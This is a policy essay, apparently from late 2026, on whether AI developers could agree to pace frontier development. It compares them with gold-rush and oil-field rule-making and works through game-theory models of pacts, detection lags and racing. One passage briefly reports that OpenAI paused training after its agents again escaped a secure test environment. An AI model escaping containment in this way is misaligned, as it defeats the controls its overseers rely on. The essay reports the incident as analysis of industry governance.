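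The chances of a law are uncertain. In September Trump rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". At the signing of the accord he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a bill more likely, but Trump could veto it.

### What they have done since

There has been little sign of a slowdown since September. Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Basu reports that OpenAI also launched products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant, on the day of the White House accord.

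These releases do not break anyone's promise. Amodei had said that pacing meant taking adequate time. Because that pledge has no number in it, a company can always claim that it took adequate time.

The measurements point to faster progress. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, when Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21 per cent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation organisation METR calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

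Neither figure is a clean test of the September pledges, because most of METR's period came before them and the companies had probably begun work on their November models before Amodei published his essay. Nothing measured so far suggests that the companies have slowed down, but if they started to in the autumn, it would show in the models of 2027.

The clearest delays came from individual companies, mostly after a scare. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August. Fortune reported that it paused training a second time in late September, after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Anthropic paused general releases on 30 November, when its newest model was weeks old. That pause is the closest yet to pacing as Amodei described it, since its stated purpose was to let safety measures catch up. None of these pauses depended on a rival doing the same, which also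 keeps them within the Sherman Act.

Embedded evaluators are the only part of the September plan that has visibly started. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. OpenAI has made the same promise, but its dismissal of three safety researchers raised doubts about how welcome outside evaluators would be there. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, one of them said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. All three dispute OpenAI's account and said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't tell who is right, though an embedded evaluator might have been able to.

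## Which conditions of frontier rule-making hold among AI developers?

Whether AI developers could cooperate more than they have so far depends partly on how closely their situation resembles that of the frontier groups whose rules lasted. Seven conditions mattered most on the frontier, and AI developers clearly meet only one of them, which is that the group is small.

| Condition | Frontier record | AI developers in December 2026 | Met? |
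|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see a breach | A man digging in another's hole was in plain view, but a whale calf killed at sea was not | Outsiders see releases but not training runs | Mostly not |
| The prize splits into claims | Miners divided ground and whalers divided whales, but hardly anyone limited the total | Each company keeps its own models, but the danger comes from everyone's speed | Not for pacing |
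| Rivals are about equally strong | Armed Americans deferred to one another and drove out weaker groups | The leaders are close, but one might pull away | For now |
| The loser can go elsewhere | A miner could walk upstream until the ground filled up | AI has many uses, but there is one race for the best model | Partly |
| Rivals share ideas of fairness | First come, first served, and small equal claims | Many agree about the danger, but not about who should wait | Partly |
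| Fighting costs more than the prize is worth | True on ordinary ground, false for Sacramento's city lots | Depends on how likely a catastrophe is | Disputed |
| There are few players | Six oil companies kept to a limit, and a thousand could not | Five American developers signed the White House accord | Yes, within the US |

### How soon would a rival notice?

A claim jumper had to occupy the claim in person, usually in view of men who knew whose it was. At the Yates oil field, an umpire checked each company's output. AI developers can see when a rival releases a model but not when the rival starts training one, and a stronger model may exist for months before anyone outside the company hears of it.

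A delay in detecting cheating can break a pact that would otherwise last. Suppose two developers agree to slow down, and each earns 3 a round while both comply. A developer that secretly speeds up earns 5 a round until the other finds out. The pact then collapses, and each earns 1 a round from then on.

Each developer cares somewhat less about the next round than about the present one. If it values each round at 0.6 of the one before, keeping the promise is worth 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 and so on, which adds up to 7.5. If the other developer notices cheating after one round, the cheater gets 5 in that round and 1 in each later round before discounting, which adds up to 6.5, so the promise holds. If the other developer takes two rounds to notice, cheating is worth 8.9 and the promise fails.

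More generally, let d be the value of the next round compared with the present one, and let k be the number of rounds before the other side notices the cheating. Keeping the pact is worth 3/(1 − d), and cheating is worth (5 − 4dᵏ)/(1 − d). The pact therefore holds when dᵏ is at least 0.5.

| Rounds before the other side notices | Lowest value of the next round at which the pact holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
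| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

A company's d may be low because it is impatient, or because the next round may never come, at least not on the same terms. A company that values the next quarter at 0.9 of this one, but sees a one-in-five chance that somebody will have won by then, has a d of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. It would keep a pact if rivals needed two quarters to catch it cheating, but not if they needed three.

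In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a similar delay in a richer model. Two firms choose how fast to develop models while safety knowledge improves at its own steady rate. When the better firm's models are ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. New models become visible, earn money and create danger only after a fixed lag. At moderate levels of risk, the firms can hold each other to a safe pace only if the lag is short enough. At high levels, they can do so however long the lag is, because a firm that cheats endangers itself.

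Developers would not need to catch every cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pact between two countries, shows that detection only has to be likely enough to make cheating no better on average than complying. Suppose the pact is worth 2.5 to each side, a cheat who gets away with it gains 5, and one who gets caught ends up with 1. Catching five cheats in eight is then enough. But neither side will sign if monitoring the other costs more than the pact is worth to it.

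Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, but only if their findings reach the other companies. An evaluator who tells only the host company about its broken promise does little to help a rival decide whether to keep its own promises.

### What is there to divide?

Frontier groups were good at dividing resources but bad at limiting the total taken, and pacing AI development means limiting a total. Developers already have something like claims to their own models, customers and data, though they quarrel over copying. These claims don't determine how fast the field moves. A pact that only settled who owned what could even speed it up, as ownership rules probably sped up whaling. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) likewise argues that joint work between developers raises the expected damage if it gets them to artificial general intelligence sooner, unless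 they pay a fee that reflects the harm to everybody else. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can do most things people can.

Rivals might instead divide time by taking turns to push ahead. Fudenberg and Koh found that, under some conditions, two firms can both do better this way than by moving at the safe pace together. Each firm waits during the other's turn because it expects its own. But these turns take models beyond what is safe, so the firms gain by accepting some risk of disaster. People outside the firms bear that risk without sharing the profit.

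### What a decisive lead does to a pact

In the two-developer example, the prospect of earning 1 instead of 3 in every later round deters each side from cheating. A company with a decisive lead, one so large that rivals can neither close it nor punish the leader, doesn't face that threat. If cheating secures such a lead, the cheat earns 5 in every round forever. That is better than 3 in every round however patient the company is, so no value of d can sustain the pact.

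Cheating may only sometimes bring a decisive lead. With d at 0.9, keeping the pact is worth 30, cheating and getting caught after one round is worth 14, and cheating without ever getting caught is worth 50. Cheating has the higher expected value if the chance of never getting caught is above about 44 per cent. If a company that escapes detection earns 20 a round after the first, cheating successfully is worth 185, and a chance of about 9 per cent is enough.

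Miners rarely faced this temptation because no one could dig fast enough to take over a whole creek, so each man had to keep dealing with the same neighbours. A Brazilian landowner came closest to a decisive lead, with enough gunmen to keep everyone else out, and he made no rules with the miners. AI developers may face the temptation if recursive self-improvement works as some of them expect, because a company whose models build better models could turn a few months' lead into a much larger one. So far no developer has moved far ahead. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all released their strongest public models within about six weeks this autumn.

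*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about leads, because it models a race that happens only once. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's level of safety. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the losing teams get 1 minus their "enmity", a number for how much they mind somebody else winning. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster and everyone gets 0.

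If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 without being overtaken. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, and would then get just below 0.3 on average. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team would get just under 0.5 by overtaking and only 0.4 by losing, so it would overtake. The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and the same enmity, it falls to 0.2.

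The model's formulas give the chance of disaster for different numbers of teams. The figures here assume that the largest possible gap in capability counts for as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

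Knowing how strong rivals' models are makes this race more dangerous, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners. In the repeated game, cheating is less attractive when rivals can see it and respond. This suggests that evaluators should publish whether a company is keeping its limit, and be more careful about publishing how strong its unreleased models are.

The two accounts of a lead are also compatible. A company far ahead can take precautions without losing its lead, which is the reasoning behind Anthropic's promise to delay if it clearly leads the race to automate research. But it takes those precautions by choice, and no longer because rivals would punish it for dropping them. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader knows exactly how likely a disaster is and would lose everything by causing one. A leader that underrated the danger would be less careful, and nobody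 could correct it.

### Somewhere else to go

A miner in California in 1849 who gave up one hole could usually find another, and a miner in Benin who lost a shaft could move to the next one, so they lost little by giving way. AI developers also have some alternatives, since a company that falls behind in coding tools can sell medical software or offer a cheaper model to people who do not need the best one.

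But much of the investment is a bet on something bigger. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Investors at that price presumably don't expect the company to settle for a comfortable third place. A developer in that position is more like the men who reached the diggings in 1853, when the ground was already taken, than those who came in 1848.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a little evidence that players who fall behind in a race turn to unsafe development. In each round, players choose between safe development, which costs 1 and moves them one step forward, and unsafe development, which costs nothing and moves them a step and a half. They compete for a prize of 4 in each round and a prize of 100 for winning the race. After the fifth round, the game has a one-in-five chance of ending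 each time, so a player can value the next round at about 0.8 of the present one. That would be enough to sustain the simpler pact above even if cheating went unseen for three rounds. The large final prize changes this, because a player who is behind has little to gain from another safe round but may still have a chance at the 100.

Laboratory players risk only small sums of money, so the experiment is probably better evidence of how strongly a prize motivates people than of how a company would weigh a disaster. Still, it suggests that the company most likely to break a pact is the one that is losing, whereas the decisive-lead argument points to the one in front, so a pact would have to satisfy both companies.

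### Who should wait?

Miners dividing a creek had rules that everyone thought of, such as first come, first served. AI developers also agree on a good deal. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, a rival developer, both signed the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and said that the world lacked the tools to set a common pace. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he signed because the letter helped establish common knowledge. Common knowledge is roughly what a focal point needs, since each company has to know that the others see the problem too.

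AI developers have no equivalent of the equal claim. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If both pause for three months, the leader keeps its six-month lead. If both agree to stop at the same level of ability, the leader gets there first and waits six months while the other catches up. Each rule treats them equally in some sense, and each company will prefer the one that suits it. In the slowdown that Fudenberg and Koh show to be stable, the leading firm holds back and the other keeps going until it catches up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which appeals mainly to companies that are already ahead.

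Developers also disagree about what counts as safe enough. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices spread because recruits, customers and journalists reward them. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the benefit doesn't justify the speedup, because Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate" and a company can set a good example from second place. He likes the way recruits spread good practices, but worries that candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

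The miners had the advantage of being able to hold their meeting. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers suing over the September statements also cite the July letter as a sign that coordination had begun months earlier. The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". If a court agrees with them, public calls for everyone to slow down could help prove an illegal agreement, which would discourage the discussions through which shared rules usually form.

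### Is the prize worth the danger?

Two miners avoided a fight when they stood to lose more from a defeat than the ground was worth. For AI developers, the equivalent of defeat is a catastrophe that ruins the companies along with everyone else, and they would reach it by racing rather than by fighting each other. The comparison is imperfect because a miner who started a fight bore much of the danger himself, while a company that speeds up spreads the added danger over all its rivals and the public.

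*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a condition for when a country in the lead would rather pause than race against a rival that has paused. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, racing would triple the leader's odds of winning, and a winner who raced would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A leader with a 30 per cent chance of losing if both pause will pause too, provided a catastrophe would be at least as bad as winning is good. A leader with a 45 per cent chance of losing has more to gain from racing, so it will pause only if a catastrophe would be at least twice as bad as winning is good. If the chance of catastrophe is only 2 per cent, the first leader will pause only if a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning is good. The decision therefore depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure and which people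 who stand to win have a motive to underestimate.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the prize speeds up a race between three companies. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI that can automate programming turns into AI that outperforms the best human experts. With all three companies racing, that takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the speed that was best for them jointly, it would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. If only one company slowed to that speed, the others would cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would then be 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring.

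These numbers rest on one group's judgements, and Gan calls them illustrative. If the race carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the common rule would still lower the risk to about 4 per cent, but the contest for the prize would explain less of the difference. The finding that one company's restraint does little is probably more reliable than any particular figure, because it follows from each company keeping the whole benefit of getting ahead while bearing only part of the danger.

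Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, while Fudenberg and Koh think it sometimes would. In Gan's model, companies choose one speed for the whole race, so none can respond to a cheater by speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. In the version where the risk is constant once AI capabilities get ahead of safety, the outcome depends on how high that risk is.

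| Rate of disaster when models are ahead of safety | What the two firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only a race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either a race or a safe pace |
| Above 1 | A safe pace, but not an endless race if each can see what the other is doing |

A convention could matter in the middle band, where each firm will slow down only if it expects the other to. Public statements like those of 12 September might help there by changing what each company expects of the rest. But if there is any lag before rivals can see a new model, an all-out race can sustain itself at every level of risk, including the bottom row.

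In the same model, if AI systems are already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leading firm prefers to keep going, because pausing until safety catches up would mean giving up too much and remaining exposed to danger in the meantime. A pact would therefore be easier to start while the gap is small. AI developers disagree about whether the gap is still small.

### How few is few enough?

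The strongest point in the developers' favour is that there are few of them. Private limits on oil production held only where ownership was at least as concentrated as it would be among about five equal companies, and five developers signed the White House accord. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams usually increase the risk, and suggested encouraging groups to merge.

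Even with only five companies, reaching agreement takes a lot of work if each pair needs its own deal, since five companies make ten pairs and eight make 28. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism* points out that being few helps developers identify partners and notice broken promises, but doesn't reduce the work each deal takes. They have to agree on who owns the results and on a contract that reveals no secrets before anyone signs, and then build a way to check on each other. A single common evaluator would save most of that work. The miners did something similar when they elected one recorder for a whole district.

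The count of five also leaves out developers in China and any newcomer who can raise the money. Miners dealt with newcomers by giving them a vote and a chance at a claim, but the oil companies' private limits at Oklahoma City broke down after 57 more companies arrived. A limit on the strongest models would hold best if training them stayed too expensive for all but a few companies, which is one reason critics suspect the leading developers of wanting to keep it expensive.

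### Six attempts by scientists and firms

There are precedents besides gold miners and oil companies. One researcher on a summer fellowship looked for cases in which private groups had tried to govern a risky technology without much help from the state. The researcher collected 20 leads from web searches, published work and colleagues, and spent an hour or two on each. The researcher then rated each lead high, moderate or low on whether private groups led the effort, whether it involved technology and whether it dealt with harm to outsiders, which counted half as much as each of the others. Seven cases looked somewhat similar to AI, but the researcher dropped one for lack of information.

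The two most successful of the remaining six involved scientists. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission from reaching Germany. Enrico Fermi reluctantly held back a result on carbon, and the National Academy of Sciences then worked with journals to withhold sensitive papers. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They went ahead despite objections from some famous colleagues, including James Watson. The less successful efforts included attempts to set limits in nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

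Five conditions seemed to help: the danger was vivid, government looked likely to step in, the field was small, and both well-known scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported the effort. AI developers meet most of these conditions to some degree. The Hugging Face incident made the danger vivid, the field is small, and senior researchers have signed the open letter. Government pressure is weaker because the White House has praised self-policing. Companies such as Nvidia, which sells the chips, could act as gatekeepers, but the accord Nvidia signed does not call for it to refuse any customer.

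The study's author warned that the ratings were subjective, that many of the cases came from biotechnology, and that a non-historian could easily read causes into a sequence of events. The study also includes only attempts at self-governance, so it can suggest what made attempts succeed but not why most industries never try.

A bigger gap is that the author wanted to rate how far the participants' interests conflicted but lacked the information to do so. AI developers differ most from Szilard's physicists on this point, because the physicists risked credit for a discovery but were not selling anything. In the closest commercial case, companies that make synthetic DNA to order agreed to screen their customers. Four companies held 80 per cent of the market, and large drug companies that bought from them pressed for the screening. The US government later published its own guidance, which was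 weaker than either of the industry's standards. AI developers' biggest customers could apply similar pressure by refusing models that no outsider had tested. Each buyer could decide this alone, without an agreement between rivals.

### Is AI a frontier at all?

A creek holds a fixed amount of gold, so what one miner takes another cannot have. Many companies can use the same AI method at once, and knowledge about AI grows as people work on it. This weakens the comparison in one respect. Restraint on a crowded river bar or in an oil field could gain people at least as much as they gave up, whereas slowing AI delays cures and products, and the only gain is safety.

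However, the objection is weaker against the parts of the frontier record that concern danger. Debris from hydraulic mines harmed the valley whether or not the gold was running out. AI developers share the risk of a catastrophe, and each of them can increase it however large the total prize becomes.

Frontier rules also had many chances to fail safely. Miners wrote hundreds of codes, and a camp with a bad one lost some gold, changed the rule at the next meeting or emptied out. The AI industry has a handful of companies, and the failure that worries them most might leave no chance to correct the rules. Evidence from groups that learned by trial and error is therefore a poor guide to preventing such a failure.

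AI developers operate under more law than miners did in 1848, with contracts, courts, trade-secret law and regulators in several countries. A promise is therefore easier to enforce in principle, but antitrust law may forbid making it.

Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, object to the word "frontier" itself. They argue that Americans have long used the idea of open territory as permission to take what belonged to others, and that "frontier AI" implies the same permission. They mention Kenyan workers who earned little more than a dollar an hour for processing data, some of it describing murder and child abuse, and compare training data to western water, which private users took while the public acquiesced. They accept that building AI products is not the same as the gold rush, but think that enormous profits can warp people's values in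 both cases.

The Californian record supports Sanders and Schneier's view of the past, since the miners who respected one another's claims also drove out foreigners and killed Native Californians. The camps' self-government was peaceful only for some people. But Sanders and Schneier draw their own warning from the frontier, so they object less to comparing AI with the gold rush than to telling only the miners' side of it. By the same reasoning, a pact between AI developers would exclude data workers, authors, people whose jobs disappear and countries without a leading company, who would have as little say as the farmers below the Yuba mines.

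### The case for private rules

Some people think private bodies should do much of the governing anyway. Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance* argues that nobody yet knows how to measure whether an AI system is safe or reliable, and that governments should avoid making rules for goals they cannot define. Its author, a newsletter writer, was about to start work for Fathom, a non-profit in this field. The essay says government is slow for a good reason, because it can imprison people and so must be predictable. On this view, a private body can change its rules as it learns because it has no such power, and government could later adopt what works, as it has often done before.

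The essay argues for private institutions that include people from across society, rather than for companies governing themselves. There might be several competing institutions, subject to openness rules and government oversight. The essay acknowledges that this means trusting the AI field with a great deal of power, but argues that the risk is worth taking.

The essay compares today's AI policy to arguing about environmental permits on a spacecraft bound for Mars when the crew should be working out how to get food and water. One reader points out the weakness in this comparison, which is that urgency depends on the rule. If someone on board were about to poison the water supply, the permit would be the urgent matter. Some proposed AI rules are urgent in the same way.

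Frontier history supports part of the essay's case. Mining camps changed their rules within months when conditions changed, and Californian courts later enforced those rules, which is very close to the sequence hoped for in the essay. But no mining camp or claim club gave a vote to the people it harmed, and its members had no reason to, so someone outside the industry would probably have to insist that a private body represent the public. A private body with no power to punish is safe to experiment with, but developers can also walk out, as the oil companies at Seminole did two months after most of them had voted to restrain drilling.
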